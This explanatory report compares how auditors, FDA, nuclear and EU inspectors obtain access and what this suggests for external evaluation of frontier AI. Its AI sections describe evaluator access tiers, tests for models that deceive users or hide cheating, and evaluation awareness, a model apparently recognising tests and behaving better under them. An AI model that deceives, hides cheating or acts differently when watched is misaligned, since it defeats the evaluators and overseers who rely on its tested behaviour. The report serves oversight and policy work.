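# How inspectors in other industries get access, and what this suggests for evaluating frontier AI

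## What does an external inspector need access to?

An external inspector is a person or body outside a company that examines the company and reports to someone other than its management. Examples include accountants who audit a company's books, officials who inspect drug factories, engineers who certify aircraft, and teams who check uranium stocks at nuclear plants. Almost everything they need to reach a conclusion, including ledgers, machines, samples and employees' knowledge, belongs to the company they are examining. The company may have good reasons to keep it private, and sometimes has bad ones. An access regime is the set of rules on what an inspector may see, when, and under what confidentiality terms, and on what happens if the company refuses.

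Modern financial auditing took shape in the nineteenth century, but outside testing of the most capable AI systems is only a few years old. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), developers who let testers see anything non-public usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. People who want firmer terms have looked for precedents in other industries.

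### State, treaty and private inspectors

State inspectors work for a government and examine companies under its law. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug factories, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects reactors, and the Comptroller of the Currency sends examiners into national banks. None of them needs the company's agreement. Bank examiners have very broad powers. The statute, which the Federal Reserve publishes as *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, provides for "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and lets examiners question the bank's officers under oath.

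Treaty inspectors work for an international body, and states owe them access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has agreements with more than 140 states that let it check that they are not using civilian nuclear programmes to make weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does comparable work at chemical plants. Treaties bind governments, but the plants often belong to private firms, so a government needs a domestic law that requires firms to admit the inspectors. In Britain, that law is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, according to guidance from DESNZ, the energy department.

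Both treaty bodies start with a declaration, in which the state lists its relevant sites and activities. The IAEA then assesses whether the declaration is correct and complete. Completeness is much harder to establish, because an inspector who visits only declared sites will never find an undeclared one. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA broader rights, exists largely to address this problem.

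Private inspectors are firms, and the company they inspect usually pays them. They include audit firms, product-testing laboratories such as Underwriters Laboratories, classification societies (which survey and certify ships) and the EU's notified bodies (which member states designate to certify products). A private inspector's access may rest on a contract alone, but a statute can also grant it. Section 499 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006* gives an auditor a right of access "at all times" to the company's books, and lets the auditor demand explanations from any officer or employee.

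The categories also overlap. US law lets makers of certain medical devices choose their inspector from a list of FDA-accredited private organisations, which then do the job of a government inspector.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine inspection regimes, most of them American. It finds that public bodies are more heavily involved where the information is sensitive, where checking compliance is expensive, where the risks are poorly understood and where a failure could badly hurt outsiders. In aviation, public bodies help to design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. The comparison is weaker evidence about who should do this work than about who does it, because it does not measure how well they do it.

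### The parts of an access regime

An access regime consists of a legal basis, a scope, rules on timing, rules on secrecy, a duty to report, and a penalty for refusal.

The legal basis for an inspection is whatever obliges the company to let the inspector in, which may be a statute, a treaty, a contract or only a promise. For American drug factories, it is a statute. Section 374 of *Title 21—Food and Drugs* (govinfo) allows an FDA officer to enter at reasonable times after showing credentials and a written notice.

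An inspector's access can cover records, premises, people, and samples or tests. Records show what the company wrote down, a walk through the premises shows whether those records match the plant, and employees can explain any gaps. Inspectors rely least on the company's own account when they take samples away and analyse them. Few inspectors get unlimited access to all of these. In a drug factory, the same US statute lets inspectors see records, processes and controls that bear on whether a drug is adulterated, but not financial data, pricing data or most personnel data. Within those limits, the FDA interprets its authority broadly, as reaching "what is reasonably necessary to achieve the objective of the inspection".

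Timing means how much warning the company gets, how often inspectors come and how long they may stay. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA must usually give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for another building on a site where its inspectors are already working.

Secrecy rules govern what inspectors may do with what they learn. The private organisations that the FDA accredits to inspect medical device makers must treat everything they learn as confidential commercial information or trade secrets, though they may share it with the government. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers inspections of chemical plants, has a separate annex on confidentiality. According to *Training on CWC Obligations for Industry*, a Swiss government course from SECO and Spiez Laboratory, the annex is meant to protect sensitive installations and keep confidential data from getting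 out during inspections.

Under the *Companies Act 2006*, a British auditor reports to the company's members, who are usually its shareholders, and not to the directors who prepared the accounts. According to the Act's official notes, an auditor who could not get all the necessary information must report that too.

The last part is the penalty for refusal, which does much to determine whether the other five parts have any effect. Under the Federal Reserve's text, if an affiliate of a US national bank (such as a company under common ownership) turns an examiner away, the bank can be fined up to $5,000 a day and can lose its right to operate.

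### What evaluators of frontier AI try to find out

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore lose this status as better ones are developed, even if it hasn't changed.

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers. Customers send in text and get text back, but learn little about how the model produced it. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests such a model or checks its developer's safety claims, such as the independent research groups METR and Apollo Research, or the UK government's AI Security Institute.

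Some evaluations look for dangerous capabilities by testing what a model could do if somebody tried hard to make it, such as helping a person with little training build a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Testers set the model tasks of this kind, or harmless tasks that need the same skills, and see how far it gets. Success proves that the model has the capability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may have refused, or the testers may have prompted it badly or given it the wrong tools. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call a capability that exists but goes undetected a false negative. Reducing false negatives is a large part of their case for giving evaluators more access. They point out that wider access would also help correct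 evaluations that overstate a danger.

Other evaluations measure behavioural propensities, meaning what a model tends to do without being pushed. They test, for example, whether it deceives its users, or cheats on a task and hides it. A model that is able to deceive might rarely do so, or do so only in situations the testers didn't think to set up. Propensities are also hard to measure because a model may be able to tell that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception, Apollo Research raised the concern that the model might have recognised the tests.

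What a developer could hand over goes well beyond a login. The main items, drawn from lists by Brundage and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues, are these:

| What the evaluator gets | What it consists of | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished model | Sending prompts and reading answers, sometimes with the safety filters off or with a version trained not to refuse | Whether the model will do something harmful, and whether it could if it did not refuse |
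| Reasoning traces | The intermediate text that a model writes while working towards an answer | Whether a poor result came from inability or from holding back |
| Earlier checkpoints | Saved copies of the model from different points in training | When a capability or a habit appeared |
| Weights and internals | The model's numbers, and the activity inside it as it runs | Capabilities and behaviours that questioning alone can miss |
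| Training records | Descriptions of the data and how the developer filtered it, and logs of computing use | What the model may have learned, and whether there are training runs that nobody mentioned |
| Transcripts of internal use | Logs of the model's work inside the company | How the model behaves outside a test |
| Staff | Interviews with engineers, managers and board members | Whether people follow the written procedures |

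Evaluators often sort access to the model itself into three grades. With black-box access, they can only ask the model questions and see its answers. White-box access gives them everything inside the model. Grey-box access is in between, and might, for instance, include the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. The borders are not settled. Charnock and colleagues count reasoning traces as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count them as grey-box, so readers learn little from a developer's statement that it gave "grey-box access" without the details.

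Evaluators find more when they have deeper access to a model. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attacks on a model's internals exposed dangerous capabilities that questioning had missed. But deeper access also exposes more of what the developer wants to protect. Someone who can see word probabilities can work out facts about the model's size and design, and a leaked record of how testers got round the safety filters would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly contain these risks, for example by letting evaluators run deep analyses through an interface so that the weights never leave the developer's servers. They concede, however, that some tools for sharing data privately are still too slow or cumbersome for large-scale use.

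Evaluators also need enough time. In one to three weeks, on their account, evaluators can often find only the obvious problems, because they have to rely on existing tests. With longer, they can build new tests for the specific model and rerun any that went wrong. A longer evaluation takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release, and the model may change while the evaluators are still working on it.

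### Where the comparison comes from

The survey in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is probably the most systematic early attempt to learn from other industries. It covers audit systems in finance, environmental protection, transport, health care and other fields, mainly in the United States, and compares them on five features: how the auditor picks its target and sets the scope, how independent the auditor is, what privileges it has, what professional standards bind it, and what happens after the audit. The systems differed on nearly everything, including who paid, but all of them, unlike outside scrutiny of AI products, gave the auditor some way to get otherwise confidential information.

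Raji and colleagues describe a voluntary audit of HireVue, a company that sells software for assessing job applicants. The auditor reviewed the documentation for a single assessment and did not independently test the company's data or models. They also describe researchers who studied Facebook's advertising system without permission and received a legal demand to stop. They conclude from their survey that an outside audit may in practice be no different from a company auditing itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and faces few consequences afterwards.

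The survey mostly covered bias and error in software that companies and public agencies were already using. Whether an unreleased model could help somebody build a weapon is a different problem, so the survey supports the general point about access better than it supports any particular rule for frontier models.

In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if designed or operated badly. Anthropic had until then mainly supported transparency laws, which require developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The essay calls for regulation modelled on the FAA. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party in four areas: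 cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The testers might be a public agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

Amodei's own company, Anthropic, would be subject to these inspections, which gives his proposal some weight but also gives Anthropic an interest in how the rules turn out. Compared with the six parts of an access regime, the proposal is detailed on the legal basis and on what should happen to a model that fails. Its list of elements omits what the testers would be entitled to see and what would happen to a developer that withheld information from them. The September 2026 promises about embedded evaluators, whose staff would work inside a developer's offices and systems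 for a period, are more relevant to those omissions.

Others who borrow from aviation are more cautious. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, a simulation study from October 2026, takes clinical research and civil aviation as its models but calls both analogies imperfect, because AI capabilities change quickly and people agree less on what a test should measure than they do for drug trials or airworthiness standards. Amodei does not expect the aviation comparison to last, because the most powerful systems may soon look less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. Nuclear inspection would then be the closer precedent.

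## What can a financial auditor demand to see, and what if the company refuses?

A company's directors prepare its annual accounts. An outside accounting firm then audits them and publishes an opinion on whether they are fair. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created in 2002, sets the standards for auditing listed companies. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, a clean or "unqualified" opinion means that the accounts are fair "in all material respects", so they may still contain many small mistakes. Whether a mistake is material depends partly on its size, but also on what it concerns and how many other figures it affects.

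According to the model report in the PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), auditors examine evidence "on a test basis", meaning that they check samples rather than every transaction. They aim for "reasonable assurance", which is well short of certainty, that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Some figures, such as how many customers will never pay, are management's estimates of the future, and the auditor can only judge whether the evidence so far supports them. Forged evidence can also deceive a competent auditor, as it did for years at Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020.

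Because auditors look at only a small sample, they have good reason to want a right to see everything. If the company decides which invoices are available, the sample will include only those it is willing to show.

### The British right of access

In Britain, *Companies Act 2006, Section 499* gives auditors the right to see a company's books and demand information from its current staff. They can also demand it from former officers and employees (about their time at the company), anyone who holds the company's records, and British subsidiaries, along with the subsidiaries' staff and auditors. People can withhold only what legal privilege protects, which is roughly their confidential dealings with lawyers. The section makes no exception for trade secrets. Prosecutors cannot use people's answers against them in a criminal trial unless the charge is misleading the auditor or failing to answer.

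Auditors have a weaker right to information from foreign subsidiaries. Section 500, *Auditor's right to information from overseas subsidiaries*, requires the British parent company to take all the steps "reasonably open to it" to get what the auditor asks for, so a parent that tries properly and fails has still done its duty.

Under section 501, *Auditor's rights to information*, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives an auditor a materially false or misleading answer can go to prison for up to two years. Someone who doesn't answer, or who answers late without a good excuse, faces only a "level 3" fine, which in England is at most £1,000. That is trivial for a large company, and under these penalties alone an executive with something to hide would do better to refuse than to lie. But the auditor can also ask a court for an injunction, and defying a court order is much more serious.

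A right to ask questions is of limited use to an auditor who doesn't know what to ask about. Section 418, *Contents of directors' report*, deals with this by requiring the directors' annual report to state that, as far as each director is aware, the auditor has all the relevant information, and that each has taken the steps they ought to have taken to find out. A director who keeps quiet about a hidden debt is therefore making a false statement. Directors who know the statement is false, or are reckless about whether it is, can also face two years in prison if they don't take reasonable steps to stop the report.

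The government plans to abolish the directors' report but keep this statement, moving it to the balance sheet just above the directors' signature. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Annex A* says the reason is that it focuses directors' minds.

### When the auditor leaves

An auditor who can't get answers may resign, and British law tries to make sure the reasons are disclosed. Under *Statement by auditor on ceasing to hold office* (2006), a group of sections in the same Act, the departing auditor of a listed company, bank or insurer must always give the company a written statement of reasons. Auditors of other companies can skip the statement in some routine cases, such as when their term ends. The company then has 14 days to send the statement to its shareholders or ask a court to block it. The court will block it if the auditor is using it to get "needless publicity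 for defamatory matter". The auditor also sends a copy to the audit regulator and, unless the court blocks the statement, to the public register of companies.

Sir Donald Brydon, who led an independent review of British auditing, found that the vast majority of auditors' resignation statements contained little of substance, according to *Driving more informative auditor resignation statements* (2022), an article from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute. Brydon wanted departing auditors to answer set questions, including whether the company had withheld information and whether managers had been unwilling to cooperate. ICAEW thought the questions useful but worried that auditors would need legal advice before answering them, causing delays. It preferred simply requiring auditors always to give a reason for leaving.

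The government agreed in 2021 that the existing rules were failing to inform shareholders. In January 2026, after almost eight years of reviews and debate, ministers dropped the audit reform bill. Board Agenda's *Government kills off audit reform bill* (2026) quotes the responsible minister as prioritising growth and less paperwork.

The right of access may also come to cover fewer companies, because it applies only when a company is audited. *Companies Act 2006, Part 16* (2006) already exempts most small private companies from audit, although shareholders with a tenth of the shares can require one. The UK government's *Modernising Corporate Reporting to support long-term economic growth* (2026), a consultation that ran from September to November 2026, proposed extending the exemption to some medium-sized companies.

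### The American approach

American securities law has no general equivalent of section 499. The auditor's access depends on a contract with the client, called an engagement letter, and on the client's need for an audit opinion. A company listed in the United States must file audited accounts each year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, and it can't make a valid filing if the auditor won't sign.

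How much pressure a company faces to provide evidence depends on what auditors do when it is missing. A restriction that keeps auditors from evidence they need to reach a conclusion is called a scope limitation. The client may impose it, or it may result from circumstances, such as poor records or an auditor being hired too late to watch the annual stock count.

The auditor first looks for a substitute for the missing evidence. For example, if nobody from the audit firm saw the stock count, later sales and delivery records might show what was in the warehouse. If this evidence is sufficient, the auditor can still give a clean opinion and doesn't mention the problem.

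If they don't settle it, the auditor has to judge how much the gap matters. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor considers how large the possible errors are and how much of the accounts they could affect. If the problem is limited to one part of the accounts, such as a single investment in a foreign company whose accounts nobody can supply, the auditor can give a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair except for any errors in the figures for that investment. The opinion has to refer to the possible errors in the accounts. An auditor who wrote only "except for the limitation on the scope of our audit" would break the standard, presumably because readers would not learn which figures to distrust.

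If the gap is too large for this, the auditor disclaims, which means declining to give an opinion and explaining why. The standard's example is a company that didn't count its stock for two years and no longer has evidence of what its property cost. A disclaimer differs from an adverse opinion, which an auditor gives after seeing enough to conclude that the accounts are wrong.

When a client significantly restricts an audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion rather than give a qualified one. Auditors who disclaim may not list the checks they completed or vouch for individual figures, because this might "overshadow the disclaimer". A company therefore can't withhold important evidence and then advertise the parts of the audit that went well.

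Under the standard, a company also can't excuse missing evidence by saying that a matter is uncertain. There is a scope limitation if evidence exists, or used to exist, and the auditor can't have it because management restricted it or didn't keep the records. There is no scope limitation if the outcome simply can't be known yet, as with a pending lawsuit.

The SEC's staff are stricter still. Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), neither a disclaimer nor an opinion with a scope qualification satisfies the filing rules. The staff treat a scope qualification as showing that the required audit never took place. Unless they grant an exception, which is rare and must be requested beforehand, the filing counts as late. A late filer can lose the use of Form S-3, a short form that lets established companies raise money from investors quickly. So a scope-qualified opinion is rarely an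 option for a listed American company, and if the auditor can't get enough evidence, the company has no valid accounts.

This seems a much stronger sanction than a £1,000 fine, but it works only if the auditor is willing to use it against a client that pays its fees and could hire another firm.

### Lying to auditors, and finding crimes

Refusing to sign also doesn't help against a company that appears to cooperate while deceiving its auditor. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress told the SEC to ban such deception more broadly, and the SEC expanded Rule 13b2-2. The rule forbids directors and officers of listed companies to make materially false statements to an auditor, or to leave out facts needed to keep a statement from being misleading. In FindLaw's copy of the rule, it also forbids them, and anyone acting under their direction, to "coerce, manipulate, mislead,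 or fraudulently influence" an auditor if they knew or should have known that this could make the accounts materially misleading.

"Should have known" means that carelessness can be enough, and the attempt need not succeed. The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), which explains the rule, gives examples that include bribes, blackmail, threatening to cancel the audit because the auditor objects to the accounts, and trying to get a troublesome partner removed. People outside the company can also break the rule, and the SEC gives the example of a customer who confirms a nonexistent debt at a director's request. Some commenters on the draft wanted the SEC to add slow answers and artificial time pressure to its list. The SEC declined to put any examples in the rule itself, but agreed that such tactics could count in some circumstances. The rule is mainly about deception and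 pressure, though, so an executive who openly refuses to hand over a file may not have broken it.

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which appears in govinfo's *Audit requirements*, requires every audit of a listed company to include procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting certain illegal acts. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities*, if the auditor finds an illegal act that is material to the accounts and senior managers don't correct it in time, the auditor reports to the board, which has one business day to tell the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC the report by the end of the next business day.

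Such reports are rare. The SEC estimates that the extra paperwork takes five hours a year for all companies combined. Boards may usually act once an auditor threatens to go over their heads, or auditors may seldom find such acts or seldom escalate them, but the estimate alone doesn't show which.

### Who inspects the auditors

Investors can't see whether an auditor accepted a poor excuse for a missing document, but in the United States the PCAOB checks. Its inspectors question the staff who did the audit and read their work papers, which record the auditor's evidence and conclusions. An audit firm must register with the PCAOB before auditing a company listed in the United States, and the SEC treats accounts audited by an unregistered firm as unaudited. If the PCAOB revokes a firm's registration, the firm's clients can't use its old reports in new filings and will generally need another firm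 to redo the work. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council oversees auditors. The bill that ministers dropped in 2026 would have set up a new regulator with more power over auditors and directors.

The PCAOB also requires foreign audit firms to open their files to its inspectors, but for years Chinese authorities would not let firms in mainland China and Hong Kong comply. The authorities argued that the work papers might contain state secrets. Many Chinese companies had sold shares in New York, so American investors were relying on audits that no American regulator could check.

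In December 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains that the PCAOB must decide whether a foreign government's position prevents it from inspecting audit firms completely. If so, companies that use those firms must first make special disclosures in their annual reports, according to the SEC. If the obstruction lasted three years in a row, the SEC would have to ban trading in their shares. The law threatened companies that had not refused anything, on the theory that the Chinese government would care about their access to American money.

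The PCAOB (2021) made its first such finding about mainland China and Hong Kong on 16 December 2021. On 26 August 2022, it signed an agreement, the Statement of Protocol, with the Chinese authorities. According to the National Law Review, its staff then worked in Hong Kong from September to November to test whether the agreement held. The PCAOB chose the two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong, without consulting the Chinese government. TMTPost, a Chinese business news site, reported that inspectors saw complete work papers with nothing blacked out, kept what they needed, and could take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

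On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding, which lifted the threat of delisting from hundreds of Chinese companies. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms* reports that the board credited the leverage the Act gave it. The timing supports this claim, although a regulator has reasons to praise a law that strengthened it. Full compliance took more than 15 years and an act of Congress, according to *Statement on PCAOB’s Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022), but the agreement came only 20 months after the Act. Later that month, Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

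The PCAOB published its first inspection reports on the two firms in May 2023. It found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits it reviewed and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong, compared with about 40% of the audits it reviewed worldwide that year. Such a deficiency means that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts might still have been right. The findings suggest that there had been problems for inspectors to find. But eight audits are a small sample, and inspectors tend to pick risky ones, so the rates are weak evidence about Chinese auditing in general.

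The PCAOB then fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in November 2023, according to its *All International Updates*. In July 2025, on chair Erica Williams's last day in office, the board revoked the registration of Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong firm, over its audit work for the coffee chain Luckin and two other companies, and fined the firm and its only partner $75,000. Williams used the case to defend the board's reach into China, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). In May 2025, the House of Representatives had voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The Senate left this out of the final law, and the board entered 2026 with its powers over foreign auditors intact.

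## How do inspectors get into premises whose owner objects?

An auditor whose client withholds evidence can refuse to sign the accounts, but can't enter the client's warehouse uninvited. Government inspectors have stronger powers. A court may authorise them to enter by force, or the law may punish an owner who keeps them out. A company that refuses may also lose its licence, or its right to sell in a particular country. The FDA relies on force, punishment and loss of market access, partly because none of them works on every factory.

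### What the FDA can ask for

The FDA's right to inspect comes from section 704 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 374) and covers factories, warehouses, and delivery vehicles. An officer must show a written notice, which is valid for the whole inspection even if the officer comes and goes over several days. The officer must start and finish the inspection reasonably promptly.

How much the officer may see depends on the product. In any factory the Act covers, the officer may inspect equipment, materials, containers and labels. In a drug factory, the officer may also see relevant records and processes, but not financial or pricing data. Sales data are also off limits, except for shipment data, which can show where a bad batch went. Personnel data are off limits except for the qualifications of technical and professional staff. Research data are off limits except for some data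 on new drugs and other products that are already subject to reporting and inspection under FDA regulations.

Since 2012, the FDA has also been able to demand a drug maker's records before a visit or instead of one. It must describe the records it wants and explain why, and the company pays to supply them. The FDA can use the records to resolve problems found in an earlier inspection, and it keeps its right to visit. A 2022 law extended these requests to makers of medical devices. It also confirmed that officers may enter sites that run clinical studies and use the electronic systems that hold the study data.

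Before leaving, an FDA inspector must give the person in charge a written report of anything that suggests a product is filthy, decomposed or made in unsanitary conditions. Inspectors use Form 483 for this, and also list other kinds of problems on it. An inspector who takes samples must leave a receipt.

Until 1953 the Act let officers in only with the owner's permission, but made it a crime to refuse them. In 1952 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of an apple processor who had turned officers away, because the law didn't give people fair warning of what it prohibited. Congress then removed the need for permission.

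### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses as well as homes. The leading case on inspections is the Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). In September 1975, an inspector from the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, arrived at an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether the inspector had a warrant. He didn't, and Barlow kept him out of the staff area. Barlow refused again after a federal court ordered him to let the inspector in. The Supreme Court ruled in Barlow's favor, five to three.

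The administrative warrant the Court required is much easier to get than a police search warrant. Police must show probable cause, meaning good reason to think they will find evidence of a crime. An agency need only show that it chose the business under a neutral plan, based for example on how many people work in each industry and how often the agency wants to inspect each area. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspector can come back unannounced.

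The government had argued that owners would use the delay in getting a warrant to hide hazards, and that a warrant so easy to get would add little to their privacy. The Court expected most owners to let inspectors in without one, and thought warrants would stop inspectors in the field from deciding for themselves whom to search. In dissent, Justice Stevens pointed out that the Constitution allows no warrants without probable cause, which a routine inspection by definition lacks. He would have asked only whether such inspections were reasonable, and thought they were.

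The Court's prediction about consent seems to have been right, at least for the FDA. According to a 1989 article on the FDA Law Blog, the agency made more than 20,000 inspections in the 1988 fiscal year and asked the Justice Department to obtain warrants for only 12.

Administrative inspection warrants are so easy to get that courts have to keep other agencies from using them in place of criminal search warrants. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to issue one for an immigration raid on a workplace, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant*. The court held that such a raid requires at least as strong a showing as a criminal search warrant does.

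### Closely regulated industries

In a few industries, the government can inspect without a warrant. The Supreme Court first recognised this exception for sellers of alcohol and guns, reasoning that anyone who enters a closely regulated trade knows inspectors will come and in effect agrees to it.

The Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) turned the exception into a test. Five plainclothes police officers had gone to a Brooklyn junkyard and asked for its licence and its records of vehicles and parts. The owner, Joseph Burger, had neither. The officers copied down serial numbers, found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen, and arrested him. The Court upheld the search. It said that a warrantless inspection of a closely regulated business is reasonable if it meets three conditions:

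1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business. In Burger's case, this was the rise in car theft.
2. The regulations need warrantless inspections in order to work. Stolen parts pass through a junkyard quickly, so officers have to arrive frequently and without warning.
3. The statute does the work of a warrant. It must make clear to owners that inspectors will come and for what purpose, and it must limit the time, place and scope of the inspections so that officers can't search however they like.

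A long history of regulation helps to show that an industry is closely regulated, but it isn't essential. The Court repeated a point from an earlier case about mines, that if that history were the only criterion, the government could never inspect a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant.

The Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015) made the exception harder to use. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could be arrested on the spot and faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court voted five to four to strike down the requirement to show the register on demand, because owners had no chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty.

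This needn't slow inspectors down much. An officer could write out an administrative subpoena, a simple form demanding the records, and the hotel could challenge it before a judge or similar official. If the officer reasonably suspected that the owner would tamper with the register in the meantime, the officer could guard it. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought it reasonable for police to look through a guest register without a subpoena or a chance for the hotel to object, given how often traffickers use motels.

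Los Angeles also argued that hotels were closely regulated. The Court replied that in 45 years it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It said that hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous" and that most of the rules they follow also apply to many other businesses. Even if hotels had qualified, the city's rule would have failed the third *Burger* condition, because it put no real limits on which hotels the police could search or how often. In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, Little read the decision as a general restriction on the older doctrine for closely regulated industries.

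Lower courts have since had to decide how far the exception for closely regulated businesses still reaches. Kansas law requires some animal businesses to open their premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. When a kennel owner challenged the state's inspections, the Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the business was closely regulated.

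Maine has had more success with a rule requiring lobster boats to carry tracking devices. The First Circuit, another appeals court, upheld the dismissal of a challenge to the rule (ELR, *Thompson v. Wilson*, 2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026 (Whittle, *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*, 2026). But the case does little to settle which industries count as closely regulated, because the lobstermen had conceded that theirs did, according to the Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Brief in Opposition* (2026).

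### Can the FDA force its way in?

Drug makers aren't on the Supreme Court's list of four, but several appeals courts have put them in the same category. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, first cites the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Jamieson-McKames Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1981), which concerned a St. Louis company that had counterfeited, mislabelled and adulterated drugs.

The court gave a good reason for treating drug factories differently from Barlow's plumbing firm. Employees can see that their workplace is dangerous and report it, but patients usually can't tell that a drug is defective until it makes them ill, so they depend more on inspectors. The court also noted that the FDA's written notice partly serves the purpose of a warrant, because the owner learns from it what the officer can and can't examine.

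A court has held that FDA officers can't force their way into a drug factory without a warrant. It followed a 1970 Supreme Court case in which tax agents had broken the lock on a caterer's liquor storeroom. That search was unlawful because Congress had made it an offence to refuse the agents but had not authorised them to enter by force without a warrant. The drug law also punishes refusal, so a factory owner who says no commits an offence, but the officers still have to get a warrant before they can go in.

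Officers had searched one of the company's sites with a warrant and another with only a notice. The court accepted the first search. It set aside the convictions on two counts that rested on evidence from the second, and asked the trial court to determine whether anyone had refused entry. An owner who didn't refuse had consented, even if they didn't know they could refuse.

In 1996, the Ninth Circuit similarly found that FDA inspections of veterinary drug makers met all three *Burger* conditions. But both decisions came before *Patel*, so a drug maker prosecuted for refusing entry might now argue that it should have had a hearing first. Congress and regulators can also set stricter limits on inspections than the Constitution requires. Regulations in the eCFR require Drug Enforcement Administration inspectors, who check companies that handle controlled drugs, to have either informed consent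 or an administrative warrant.

### Punishing refusal and concealment

The threat of punishment can open a door without force, but only if the penalty is large enough. At the time of the St. Louis case, refusing an FDA inspection carried at most a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. As in British audit law, federal law generally treats deception more harshly than an open refusal. The main offences are in title 18 of the U.S. Code:

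| Section | What it forbids | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| 1001 | Knowingly making a materially false statement to the federal government, or concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme | 5 years (8 if terrorism is involved) |
| 1505 | Corruptly, or by threats or force, obstructing a proceeding before a federal agency | 5 years (8 if terrorism is involved) |
| 1517 | Corruptly obstructing a federal agency's examination of a financial institution | 5 years |
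| 1519 | Destroying, altering or falsifying a record or object to impede a federal investigation or other agency matter | 20 years |

Congress added section 1519 in 2002, after the Enron scandal, in which the company's auditor shredded documents. It covers records destroyed before an investigation begins, if the aim was to obstruct one. But in 2015 the Supreme Court held that it covers only objects used to record or preserve information, so it didn't apply to a fisherman who had undersized fish thrown overboard after an inspector measured them.

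The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, relies more on fines. Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003 lets its inspectors enter a company's premises, examine and copy paper and computer records, and seal rooms and files for as long as they need to. They can also question any member of staff on the spot about facts or documents relating to the inspection. The company must submit if the Commission has ordered the inspection by a formal decision.

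The Commission has no police force, so if a company resists, the EU member state must help the inspectors, with police if necessary. National law may require a judge's approval for this. The judge can check that the Commission's decision is genuine and that the planned use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't reconsider whether the inspection is needed. An American judge deciding on an administrative warrant also checks fairly little, but does look at how the agency chose the business.

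The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its total turnover in the previous year if it refuses an inspection, hands over incomplete records, gives misleading answers or breaks a seal. If the company keeps refusing, the Commission can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Unlike a fixed $1,000 fine, these limits rise with the company's turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the 1% limit is €100 million.

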